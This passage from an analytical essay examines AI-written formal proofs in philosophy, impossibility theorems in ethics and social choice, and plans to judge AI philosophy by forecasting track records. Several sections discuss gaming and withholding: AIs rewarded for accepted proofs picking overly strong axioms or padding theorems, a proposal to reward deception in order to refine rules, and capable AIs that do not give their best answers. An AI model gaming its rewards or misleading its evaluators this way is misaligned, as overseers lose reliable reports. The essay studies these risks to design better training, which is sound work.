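The program also cannot check whether the axioms mean what Gödel meant. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) quotes him as saying that he meant positive "in the moral aesthetic sense", but nothing in the axioms requires this. Nitpick showed that one amended set of axioms was consistent by producing a model with one world and two individuals. In this model, the positive properties are exactly the ones that one of the individuals has, so that individual is God-like. The axioms and the conclusion are all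 true in the model, but no theologian would accept that individual as God.

Benzmüller and colleagues argue that Gödel would have excluded such tiny models because he believed that mathematical objects really exist, which leads to infinitely many positive properties. Adding numbers to the model makes it larger but doesn't seem to make "positive" any more moral. In a single world containing Dahlia, Bertie and all the numbers, "positive" could still mean "had by Dahlia".

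Some assumptions enter an argument without anyone choosing them for it. For example, some mathematical software defines 1/0 as 0 so that rules about division need no exceptions. It is then a theorem that some object equals 1/0. Benzmüller and colleagues don't object to the convention, but they worry that later users and AI systems will inherit such choices without noticing them. This is mostly harmless in mathematics, but in an argument about what exists, it could amount to assuming the conclusion.

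### When the AI writes the axioms

In Benzmüller's project, most of the axioms came from his published work with Scott, so Claude had little opportunity to choose convenient ones. An AI given an essay and asked for a checked proof of its thesis would have much more freedom, because it would write the definitions and axioms itself. Someone would then have to judge whether they match the essay. That judgment depends partly on how convincing the translation looks, so the AI's persuasiveness can again affect the result.

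For instance, an AI might formalize the debate about free will. It could define "controlling an action" to mean that one would have acted differently if one had wanted to. From the premise that people usually would have, it could prove in Lean that people usually control their actions. But the definition assumes Alice's side of the earlier debate. Bob's woman with a paralyzing fear of dogs would count as controlling her failure to stroke one, and the proof would not address his objection.

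Most readers would catch a definition this blunt if they looked at it, but Gödel's argument suggests that subtler errors could be harder to catch. His definition of essence lacked one short requirement, which led to a contradiction. The conjunction axiom looked like a fair rendering of "any number", but applying it to an empty collection proved God's existence. In both cases, readers had only a handful of axioms and definitions to inspect, while a formalized ethical theory might have hundreds.

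Rewarding the AI for accepted proofs makes this worse. If the AI's axioms are weaker than what the author meant, the proof will usually fail and the AI will try again, but if they are too strong, the proof goes through. An AI that makes innocent mistakes in both directions will therefore tend to submit the ones that favor the conclusion. If the developers also reward it when a reader approves the translation, they are selecting for axioms that are too strong but look right. The reader may also be less careful once the proof assistant has accepted the proof, since it is easy to mistake that for a verdict on the whole argument.

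Developers could reduce the problem by having people fix the axioms before the AI starts the proof, and preferably before anyone knows which axioms would be enough. Even a careful expert finds this difficult. Benzmüller recommends his reading of the conjunction axiom because of the wording of Gödel's footnote, and he openly treats this as a choice rather than something he derived, but he made it knowing what each of the five readings would prove.

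Two people, or two unrelated AI systems, could also translate the same text separately. A proof assistant can then check whether the two sets of axioms are equivalent, without anyone judging which looks better. If they aren't equivalent, the difference often points to an ambiguity in the original, as happened with "any number". Agreement is weaker evidence, because both translators may have made the same natural mistake.

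A more aggressive test looks for consequences that the argument's author would not want. A prover can search for a contradiction, and a model finder can look for absurd situations in which every axiom is true. For Gödel's argument, these searches produced the empty essence and Aunt Dahlia's divinity. Neither discovery required trusting whoever wrote the axioms. People must still decide whether an unwelcome consequence is a reason to reject the axioms, and Kovač and Anderson reached opposite decisions about modal collapse.

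## Impossibility theorems in ethics and social choice

An impossibility theorem proves that a set of principles can't all hold. Researchers look for such contradictions deliberately, whereas LEO-II found the one in Gödel's axioms by accident. The most useful theorems combine principles that each look attractive, so anyone inclined to accept them all must give up at least one, though the theorem doesn't determine which. A program can check the proof, and the result still bears on an open philosophical question, so writing such theorems looks like a promising test for an AI.

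### One book, two readers

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that two popular principles conflict. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better for society. According to *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), economists normally expect any reasonable notion of social welfare to satisfy this principle. The liberty principle holds that at least two people each have some private matter, a pair of outcomes that society ranks the way that person does.

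The usual example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their preferences, from best to worst:

- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.
- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.

Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy Prude's discomfort more. Prude would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd have the pleasure.

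| Comparison | Principle that applies | Better for society |
|---|---|---|
| Lewd reads it or nobody does | Liberty, since only Lewd's reading is at stake | Lewd reads it |
| Prude reads it or nobody does | Liberty, since only Prude's reading is at stake | Nobody reads it |
| Prude reads it or Lewd does | Pareto, since both men prefer the same outcome | Prude reads it |

Every outcome is worse than one of the others, so society has no best option. If each man decides for himself, Lewd reads the book, although both prefer that Prude read it.

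The conflict doesn't require the two private matters to share an outcome, as they do in this example (nobody reads the book). Suppose Ann decides between outcomes a and b, and Bob decides between c and d. Ann's ranking is d, a, b, c and Bob's is b, c, d, a. Liberty makes a better than b and c better than d. Ann and Bob both prefer b to c and d to a, so the ranking again goes in a circle.

Three responses are compatible with the theorem. One is to reject the Pareto principle when it relies on preferences about other people's lives. Another is to let people lose control of their private matters in such cases. A third is to require a social ranking only when people don't have meddlesome preferences, though Econlib comments that what Sen calls "nosiness" is far from exceptional in a free society.

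### Arrhenius's theorem

Population ethics asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Parfit noticed that some plausible theories imply what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population with excellent lives, there is some population of people whose lives are barely worth living that is better. A few philosophers accept this. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore looked for conditions that are harder to reject, and proved that no ranking of populations meets all five of these:

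- Egalitarian dominance: of two populations of the same size, one is better if its members are all equally well off and better off than everyone in the other.
- Non-extreme priority: a slight gain for one person doesn't justify reducing enough other people from excellent lives to lives barely worth living.
- Non-elitism: a slight loss for one person is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
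- Weak non-sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding them is no better than adding any number of lives worth living.
- Quality addition: whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, violates the last condition. Enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any amount of suffering.

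The proof compares five populations, which Arrhenius makes large enough for each condition to apply. Welfare levels 1, 2 and 3 are the lowest at which life is worth living.

| Population | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|
| P: excellent lives and some terrible ones | Non-extreme priority |
| Q: fewer excellent lives, and some at level 3 | Quality addition and non-extreme priority |
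| R: a huge number of lives, all at level 3 | Egalitarian dominance, which makes R strictly better |
| S: as many lives as in R, all at level 1 or 2 | Non-elitism |
| T: the excellent lives from P, and a huge number at level 1 | Weak non-sadism, which makes T at least as good as P |

The comparisons in the table lead from P back to P, so P would have to be better than itself, which is impossible. Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false.

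Some philosophers avoid the circle by denying that "better than" is transitive, so that P could be better than R and R better than S without P being better than S. Arrhenius replies that he can restate such theorems in terms of what we ought to choose, so that every available option is forbidden. Another response is to deny that a finite number of slight steps can lead from a very good life to a very bad one. The comparison of P with Q depends on such steps to raise each terrible life to level 3.

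Expert proofs in this area can also need correction. Teruji Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* shortens the proofs of a series of these theorems and repairs an apparent problem with the sixth, Arrhenius's favorite. A proof assistant could help with such work. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) encodes a paradox about the Repugnant Conclusion in Isabelle/HOL and suggests a less drastic solution than giving up transitivity.

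### Searching for theorems by computer

Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, had a computer look for new impossibility theorems. Their subject was how to rank sets of prizes when you will receive one prize from the set but don't know which. One of their theorems needs only four prizes, which could be gold, silver, bronze and tin medals:

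1. Someone who dislikes uncertainty prefers silver for sure to an unknown choice of gold or bronze.
2. Adding the same medal to two sets shouldn't reverse their order. With tin added to both, {silver, tin} is at least as good as {gold, bronze, tin}.
3. {bronze, tin} is better than {tin} alone, because bronze is better than tin. With gold added to both, {gold, bronze, tin} is at least as good as {gold, tin}.
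4. {gold, tin} is better than {silver, tin}, because gold is better than silver.
5. By steps 3 and 4, {gold, bronze, tin} is better than {silver, tin}, which contradicts step 2.

The proof is short, but experts had missed the contradiction. In 2000, three economists published a theorem implying that all four principles could hold together. Another economist found a mistake in 2003 but did not show that the principles conflict.

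The search used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of "true" and "false" satisfies a list of logical conditions. Six prizes form 63 possible sets, and there are about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ ways to rank those sets, too many to try one by one. Geist and Endriss described a ranking with about 4,000 true-or-false statements, such as "this set is at least as good as that one", and translated each principle into conditions on those statements. The solver took about five seconds to confirm a 1984 theorem about six prizes.

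Geist and Endriss proved that no suitable ranking exists for seven prizes either, provided the principles have a certain logical form. If a ranking worked for seven prizes, deleting one prize and every set containing it would leave a ranking for six that still satisfied the principles, which was already ruled out. The required form excludes principles that require some prize to exist, because the deletion might remove that prize. Earlier researchers had used a SAT solver to prove Arrow's theorem, a result about combining voters' preferences, but they needed a separate argument for each theorem to get from small cases to large ones.

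Geist and Endriss tested every combination drawn from 20 principles in the literature, with up to eight prizes. That made about 8.4 million problems, which would have taken roughly 100 days at one second each. Their program finished in about a day by skipping problems whose answers followed from earlier ones. Of the roughly one million combinations, 312,432 were inconsistent. Most of these only added unnecessary principles to a smaller inconsistent set, and removing those left 84 theorems.

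Two of these theorems were already known, and many others were variations on known results or followed directly from them. One combined a principle of avoiding uncertainty with a principle of seeking it, which obviously conflict. Geist and Endriss thought more highly of a theorem that needed no principle rewarding the addition of a better prize, because every earlier theorem they knew of had relied on such a principle.

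### Three proofs by Claude

A SAT solver only tests principles that somebody has supplied, but a language model can also propose them. A 2026 forum post suggested having AI write philosophical proofs, on the grounds that models can go through ideas quickly and have become fairly good at formal work. Its author tried this in three sessions with Claude, giving different guidance each time.

The first proof showed that uncertainty about which moral theory is true doesn't help one avoid Arrhenius's result. The author found this somewhat interesting, though intuitively obvious. The second concerned a theory that values both total welfare and reducing individuals' most serious complaints. The author judged it uninteresting because the result followed directly from how reducing complaints was defined. The third proved that an aligned AI agent can't satisfy five reasonable conditions, but it was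 a trivial special case of Sen's theorem. Claude pointed out the weaknesses in the second and third proofs without being asked.

A commenter called the proofs pretty bad. The first proof introduced a principle that its argument never used, and Claude went back and forth about whether the principle mattered. Another used "e.g." and examples to state part of a supposedly exact condition. The commenter had found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy in general, including the parts that look mathematical, such as inventing proofs and finding counterexamples.

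He wasn't sure why. Developers can automatically reward correct mathematics during training but can't easily do the same for philosophy. Still, he would have expected more of the mathematical skill to carry over. He also guessed that the training text contains little bad mathematical reasoning but a huge amount of bad philosophical reasoning. He suspected that Claude hadn't used extended reasoning, though he doubted it would have made much difference.

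All of this evidence is informal. The author had done only a quick sanity check of three proofs and didn't specify the model in the post. One commenter's experience doesn't establish how good current systems are either.

### A theorem found by GPT-6 Astra

AI has done much better on a precisely stated question in voting theory. Suppose 100 voters elect a committee of 10 by marking the candidates they approve of, and each voter wants as many approved candidates as possible to win. Every 10 voters have a claim to one seat. A committee is in the "core" if no group of voters can use its share of the seats to choose candidates who would give every member more approved winners. Researchers introduced this standard in 2017 and had wondered since then whether every election has a committee that meets it.

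In May 2026, *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proved that a committee in the core always exists when the ballots follow at most seven different patterns. By September, Becker, Greger and Peters had a general proof. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found a new voting rule and the proof that it works.

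The proof uses imaginary payments. Each voter has $1, pays some of it to winners they approve of, and keeps at least as much as their largest payment. No winner receives more than $10, and the supporters of each losing candidate have less than $10 left between them. The new rule always finds a committee for which such payments exist.

These payments rule out objections from any group. Suppose a group of voters proposes its own list of candidates. We charge each member their old payment for every approved winner on the list, and all their remaining money for every newcomer they approve of. Each member would gain at least one approved candidate, so each is charged at least $1 in total. But the charges for any candidate on the list add up to at most $10, and to less than $10 for a newcomer. The group therefore has fewer than 10 members per candidate, too few to claim the seats.

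The researchers had first asked the model only for an approximate solution. Their repeated requests for improvements led it to the new method, and they suggested aiming for a property stronger than the core. They then checked and rewrote the proofs, and Lean has verified that a committee in the core always exists. Language models supplied many of the proofs in *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* (2026), and the researchers there regard the questions they asked as their own technical contribution.

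Other results are less impressive. In one test in *Stable Menus of Public Goods* (2026), a language model was slightly less effective than a first-year doctoral student. Two of its three attempts made no progress, and the third produced a claimed improvement whose proof appears to be wrong.

GPT-6 Astra may be a stronger model than the one in the forum trial, but the tasks also differed. For GPT-6 Astra's task, people had already decided that the core was worth asking about and had defined it exactly. Claude had to find principles whose conflict would matter to anyone, and that was where it mostly failed.

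### Validity, novelty and importance

Once the axioms are fixed, a proof's validity can be checked mechanically. *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* (2026) relies on this. GPT-5.6 Sol helped to explore the proof, but "AI-generated output is not treated as mathematical evidence", and readers can run the checking programs themselves. As with Gödel's axioms, checking the proof does not establish whether the axioms capture the intended ideas.

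A program can only partly check whether a theorem is new. It can test whether the theorem follows from others in a formal library, but the library may be missing published results. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a system that rediscovered a published theorem. A known result can also be restated in different terms. Claude's theorem about AI agents had the same structure as Sen's but was not about books or readers, so somebody had to recognize the resemblance before a proof assistant could confirm that one theorem implies the other.

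A theorem's importance is a matter of judgment. The nine-seat theorem is valid, but it is a special case of the general theorem from the same month. A program could detect this, but it could not determine whether anyone should care about the core. The forum post's author expected such judging to be the hard part and suggested having a second model filter out trivial proofs. That would make the signal judge-mediated, much like expert ratings of arguments.

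Researchers have looked for mechanical signs of importance, at least in mathematics. In *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), a small automated prover attempted 8,539 theorems 32 times each. It proved 38.1% of randomly chosen theorems at least once, but only 8.2% of those labeled as notable. Part of this gap reflects subject and length, since it proved 17.5% of unlabeled theorems that were similar in both. Difficulty is therefore some evidence of importance, though many difficult theorems interest no one.

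### What a reward for valid proofs would teach

An AI rewarded only for valid proofs would have little reason to look for important theorems. It could take Sen's two principles, add a third about keeping promises, and correctly prove that all three can't hold together. In the search by Geist and Endriss, inconsistent combinations outnumbered the 84 theorems by about 3,700 to one, so adding unnecessary principles would be a far easier way to earn rewards. If the small prover's results are typical, an AI rewarded per proof would also earn the most by avoiding notable theorems.

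Developers can block the simplest tricks by rewarding only theorems that have no unnecessary principles and don't follow from a library of known results. *Aristotle* (2025), a mathematical prover, already trains on proofs filtered for nontriviality. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that rewarding novelty is not enough even in mathematics, because only some new results are interesting. The system in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) therefore keeps theorems that are useful in later proofs.

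Usefulness in later proofs is a better measure of a theorem's value in mathematics than in ethics. Sen's theorem matters mainly because people want both liberty and the Pareto principle, and they would still want both if nobody used the theorem in another proof. To reward theorems like Sen's, developers would need to know which principles people find attractive. If they asked judges to rate the AI's principles, appeal could again affect the score, though the judges would examine only a few sentences instead of a whole essay.

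Taking the principles from a fixed list, as Geist and Endriss did, would avoid this problem and make the score judge-independent. But their SAT solver did very well with no understanding of prizes or uncertainty, so a high score would be poor evidence of philosophical competence. An AI trained this way might well become good at noticing when a person's principles conflict, which is a useful philosophical skill. It would not learn which principle to give up, because the reward would be the same whichever it chose. To test that judgment, developers would have to use other questions whose answers somebody eventually finds out.

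## Track records on checkable questions

Forecasts, proofs and scientific predictions usually turn out right or wrong, so an AI can build a track record on them. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, proposed on the 80,000 Hours podcast that we use such records to decide which AI to believe about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan for getting AI to reason about philosophy.

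### Shulman's plan

In Bentham's Bulldog's version, developers train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or broad approaches to forming beliefs. One AI might rely on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer general principles or simple theories. The developers see which AI does best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They then ask the winner philosophical questions and trust its answers.

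Anthropic has a method for training a model to follow rules written in ordinary language, in which another model checks whether its responses comply. Shulman would use this method with rules of good reasoning. Under one rule, the AI would imagine that the parties to a dispute had swapped political sides. Under another, it would state its hypothesis before looking at the data, a practice that has worked well for human scientists. According to Shulman, only about half of the results in prestigious journals may hold up when somebody repeats the study. Results from Registered Reports, which a journal accepts or rejects before the results are known, seem to hold up about as often as they should.

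He wants the rules to be as few and simple as possible. Otherwise, a developer could write the answer to every test question into them, and a perfect score would mean nothing. He would also reward an AI for deceiving people while obeying the rules, and keep improving the rules until the AI could no longer do so.

The selection step is judge-independent. Developers fix the scoring rule in advance and a program compares the AI's answers with the known results, so persuasive writing doesn't raise the score. During training, a model judges whether each AI follows its rules, but that judgment can't change whether a forecast is scored as correct.

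However, nobody checks the last step. If the winner says that insects feel pain, its excellent record in chemistry supports that answer only to the extent that skill in chemistry carries over to questions about minds.

Some disputes depend less on this assumption. When the podcast's host asked which controversies the plan might resolve, Shulman preferred old examples to avoid offending anyone. People once argued that women should be barred from certain professions because they didn't want to enter them, but if that were true, the ban would have been unnecessary. They also wrongly predicted that reform would harm society. An AI with a good forecasting record could help a lot with arguments like these, but it would help less with Newcomb's problem, where both sides can agree on every fact about the boxes and the predictor.

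### What a good record is worth

Suppose developers test 20 methods of forming beliefs, and checkable performance and philosophical performance each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the method with the best checkable performance will then score about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on checkable questions. Its expected philosophical performance is about 1.87 times the correlation between the two kinds of performance.

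| Correlation | Winner's expected philosophical performance | Chance that the winner is above average at philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 57% |

With a correlation of 0.1, the winner is only slightly better than a method chosen at random. Testing more methods doesn't help much. The winner among 1,000 methods would average 0.32, which is less than the winner among 20 would average if the correlation were 0.2.

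The easily swayed judge in the earlier selection model weights appeal three times as heavily as quality, and that judge's scores have a correlation of 0.32 with quality. By the same calculation, if performance on checkable questions has a correlation below 0.32 with philosophical performance, developers would do better to let this judge choose than to select on checkable questions.

Nobody can directly measure the correlation between track records on checkable questions and philosophical competence, because that would require a trustworthy score for philosophy. With such a score, researchers could pick the best method without looking at track records. But they can test whether skill carries over from one checkable field to another.

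### What mathematics training improves

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. For some copies, the prompts were competition mathematics problems, and a program checked the final answers. For others, the prompts were ordinary chat requests, and a reward model built from human preferences scored the replies.

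| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with a program as checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The mathematics prompts included almost no programming, yet they raised the programming score by 24 points, which is good evidence of transfer between two checkable fields. Mathematics training also raised the open-ended score by about 26 points, but to less than half the score that chat training produced. More checkable questions didn't seem to close the gap. A similar model trained by another team on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3%. Transfer among checkable fields was also uneven, since mathematics training left the score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, unchanged at 43.4%.

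The open-ended scores come from an AI judge, which makes the gap harder to interpret. Chat training rewarded answers that one model of human preferences scored highly, so some of the chat-trained copy's lead with another judge may reflect appeal rather than quality. Its lead on a second open-ended test survived a correction for length and formatting, but that correction doesn't cover other sources of appeal.

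Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. One explanation is that both mainly brought out mathematical ability the model already had. *Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, cites evidence that training on checkable answers works largely this way. If so, mathematics training might help with philosophy only to the extent that the model had already picked up philosophical skill from its training text. That could also explain why approval training raised correctness here but barely did for Wen and colleagues, whose models may have had less unused ability.

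Other evidence is narrower. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on some tasks improved performance on related ones, by 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra. There is little evidence about philosophy beyond the finding that "thinking" modes didn't consistently improve ratings of arguments. Developers probably train these modes mainly on mathematics and programming.

Shulman's plan uses checkable questions to choose among methods, and results from Yin and colleagues allow a rough test of that approach. They trained eight versions of the model with different prompts and rewards. The version with the best MATH500 score got 46.5% on the open-ended test, barely above the average of 44.1% and well below the best score of 61.2%. Across the eight versions, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.08.

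That low correlation doesn't show that mathematics and open-ended writing are unrelated. The correlation between mathematics and programming across the same eight versions is even lower, at 0.01, although training clearly raised both. The eight mathematics scores were all between 77.6% and 81.0%, so the differences between them carried little information. If we add the untrained model, which did worse on all three tests, mathematics' correlation rises to 0.75 with open-ended requests and 0.90 with programming.

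A track record may therefore be good for separating capable AIs from poor ones but bad for ranking the capable ones. Shulman's plan would require ranking capable AIs, because every contestant would already be superintelligent.

### Evolution and cryptographers

Bentham's Bulldog defends transfer by analogy with human beings. Solving Newcomb's problem didn't help our ancestors have more children, but evolution favored a general ability to reason for other purposes, and people then used that ability to acquire some philosophical knowledge. He argues that something similar could happen with AI, especially if developers try to make it happen. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

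Shulman also gives examples of things people know but can't directly check, such as that stars still exist after they have receded beyond the visible universe. A commenter replied that people know this from physics, which is based on a great deal of observation. The commenter seems to be right, but this supports Shulman's point, because people trust physics for its record on checkable questions and then use it to answer one they can't check. That step is short because the same physical laws apply to stars on both sides of the boundary, whereas no known law connects the behavior of stars with the wrongness of killing.

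The analogy also assumes that people have philosophical knowledge, and evolutionary debunking arguments challenge this for morality. If evolution would have given us the same moral beliefs whether or not they were true, then the fact that we hold them is poor evidence that they are true. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that such arguments make it difficult even to state what it would mean to align AI with the right values. A similar challenge would apply to an AI selected for good forecasts, since its moral intuitions would have played no part in its success.

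In an exchange with Shulman, Dai said he finds it suspicious that the same AI techniques should work equally well for science and philosophy, because people understand the methods of science much better and the two fields' methods don't seem very similar. When someone asked whether people who are good at one aren't usually good at the other, as Dai is, he answered that many people are far better than he is at technical work but far worse at philosophy, or at least show little interest in it. Cryptographers have to be intelligent and careful, yet he thinks most aren't particularly good philosophers. He suggested that good philosophy might also require "good philosophical intuitions", but had little idea how to break that down.

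This is only one person's impression, and he judged the cryptographers' philosophy by his own standards, but it fits the pattern among the eight models. Intelligence and care may well help with philosophy in general, even if they explain little of the difference between people who all have plenty of both.

### Rules that forecasting can't test

Shulman's plan faces a problem because two AIs could follow the same rules and forecast equally well, yet start from different moral intuitions. One might find it obvious that an insect's suffering matters, while the other finds it obvious that it doesn't. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reasoning alone may not correct a bad starting point, but hopes that superintelligent AIs would at least avoid common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem.

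Some of the rules would also go untested. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses how much attention an AI should pay to who is making an argument. When a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax, for instance, its departure from its expected position is itself evidence. Forecasting can test this rule, because an AI that ignores such evidence should make worse predictions. But it can hardly test how much weight to give moral intuitions about particular cases. If half of the 20 constitutions trust those intuitions and half don't, whether the winner trusts them will be more or less a matter of luck.

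A rule could even help in science but do harm in ethics. For example, a strong preference for simple theories is fairly safe in physics, because observations will show when a theory is too simple. In ethics, the same preference would favor a theory with one principle over a theory with five, and if value really is complicated, no observation would correct the mistake.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that if excellent constitutions in other fields don't produce good philosophy, it is hard to see what could assure us that an AI had the right answers. A commenter objected that developers could supplement extrapolation with careful reasoning to adjust for known differences between the two kinds of question. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that developers should probably also test the AIs on philosophical questions where people are confident of the answer, which might catch an AI with bizarre intuitions.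 However, the answer key would record what people find convincing, so this part of the test would be judge-mediated.

### When several AIs agree

Bentham's Bulldog would trust an answer more if different AIs converged on it. Shulman notes that scientists from different religions reach the same conclusions about dinosaurs even though their creation stories conflict. He expects similar agreement if political opponents each train an AI for predictive accuracy and then use the same techniques to read out what it believes.

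Agreement is strong evidence only if the AIs make their mistakes independently. Suppose five AIs each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they are independent and all five agree, their answer is 98.6% likely to be right. If there is instead a 10% chance that they are all repeating one source, which is itself right 70% of the time, the figure falls to 87%. If the chance of a common source is 50%, the figure falls to 74%, hardly better than asking one AI.

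In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) point out that modern models are all closely related because developers trained them, directly or indirectly, on the web. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

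*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations probably exaggerate the models' shared bias. If an event with a 10% chance happens, even good forecasters with nothing in common will all have guessed too low. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, but the evidence from them can be thin. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed six of 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and a Claude model sometimes confidently chose the same wrong option, but the sample was too small to show that this happened more often than by chance.

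Giving 20 copies of one model different constitutions wouldn't make their intuitions independent, because those intuitions would still come from the same text. If the copies all agreed that killing is worse than letting die, their agreement might mainly reflect what people tend to write. Shared errors would also be harder to discover in philosophy than in forecasting, where predictions can eventually be checked against events. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, since it shows that at least one of the AIs is wrong.

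### Making philosophy useful for something else

In the exchange about training AI to sound plausible, the commenter who disagreed with Dai also suggested training an AI in an environment where good philosophy helps it achieve some other goal, but had no idea what such an environment would look like. Dai found the suggestion interesting and proposed trying many environments, seeing which ones produce AIs that do something like philosophy, and looking for patterns. The reward could be judge-independent, but deciding what looks like philosophy would require a judge.

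Newcomb's problem shows how hard it would be to design a neutral environment. If developers put an AI in a simulation of the problem and rewarded it with the money it won, it would soon learn to take one box, because that would earn far more on average. But defenders of causal decision theory already know that people who take one box tend to end up richer, and they reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. The training would lead the AI to side with their opponents without showing that this reply is wrong.

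Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* connects philosophy with extending concepts to unfamiliar situations, which AIs will often have to do. An environment could give an AI a rule and then present cases that its writers hadn't foreseen. The score is judge-independent if it depends on a physical outcome, such as whether a bridge stands after the AI extends a safety rule, but somebody probably has to judge whether the AI extended a rule about honesty well.

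Carlsmith distinguishes being capable of good philosophy from being disposed to do it. The commenter likewise noted that a capable AI might still not give people its best answers. No published experiment seems to have trained an AI in an environment designed to make philosophy useful.

### Rediscovering later arguments

Shulman also proposes testing methods of reasoning on the past, for example by asking whether an AI with only the data available in 1900 could have foreseen quantum mechanics. Researchers have begun to build models that could be used for such tests. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists others whose training text ends between 1875 and 1913. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a smaller model that its developer trained on pre-1900 text, then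 on physics texts, and evaluated on physics.

A philosophical version could use the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published counterexamples that convinced most philosophers the definition is wrong. A tester could give an older model the definition and see whether it finds a counterexample of the same kind. No one appears to have run such an experiment on this or any other philosophical argument.

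Choosing the arguments would take some care. In 1912, half a century before Gettier, Bertrand Russell described a true belief that wasn't knowledge, so a model trained on text up to 1930 might be repeating him if it produced a Gettier case. Later text can also slip into the training data, and talkie picked up some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany despite filtering. Its developers also used Claude models to train it for conversation, which may have passed on modern ideas. Newcomb's problem and Sen's theorem would be better tests for a model with a 1930 cutoff, since both appeared in print decades later. A proof assistant could check a rediscovered version of Sen's theorem.

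For most other arguments, the answer key would depend on what later philosophers found important. A model trained only on text up to 1900 that produced logical positivism would have impressed many philosophers in 1935 but would impress far fewer today. A model that found a better argument than any philosopher has would get no credit for it.

Still, rediscovery tests could come closest to measuring the missing correlation. Developers could train 20 AIs with different constitutions on the same body of old text, then score each separately on rediscovering later scientific discoveries and later philosophical arguments. If the best at one were usually the best at the other, that would support Shulman's plan. Existing models are probably much too weak for this. When Levine and colleagues showed their older models examples of Python programs and asked for new ones, the correct answers were all single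 lines or small edits to the examples. In talkie's most impressive solution, it changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a program that encoded a message into one that decoded it.
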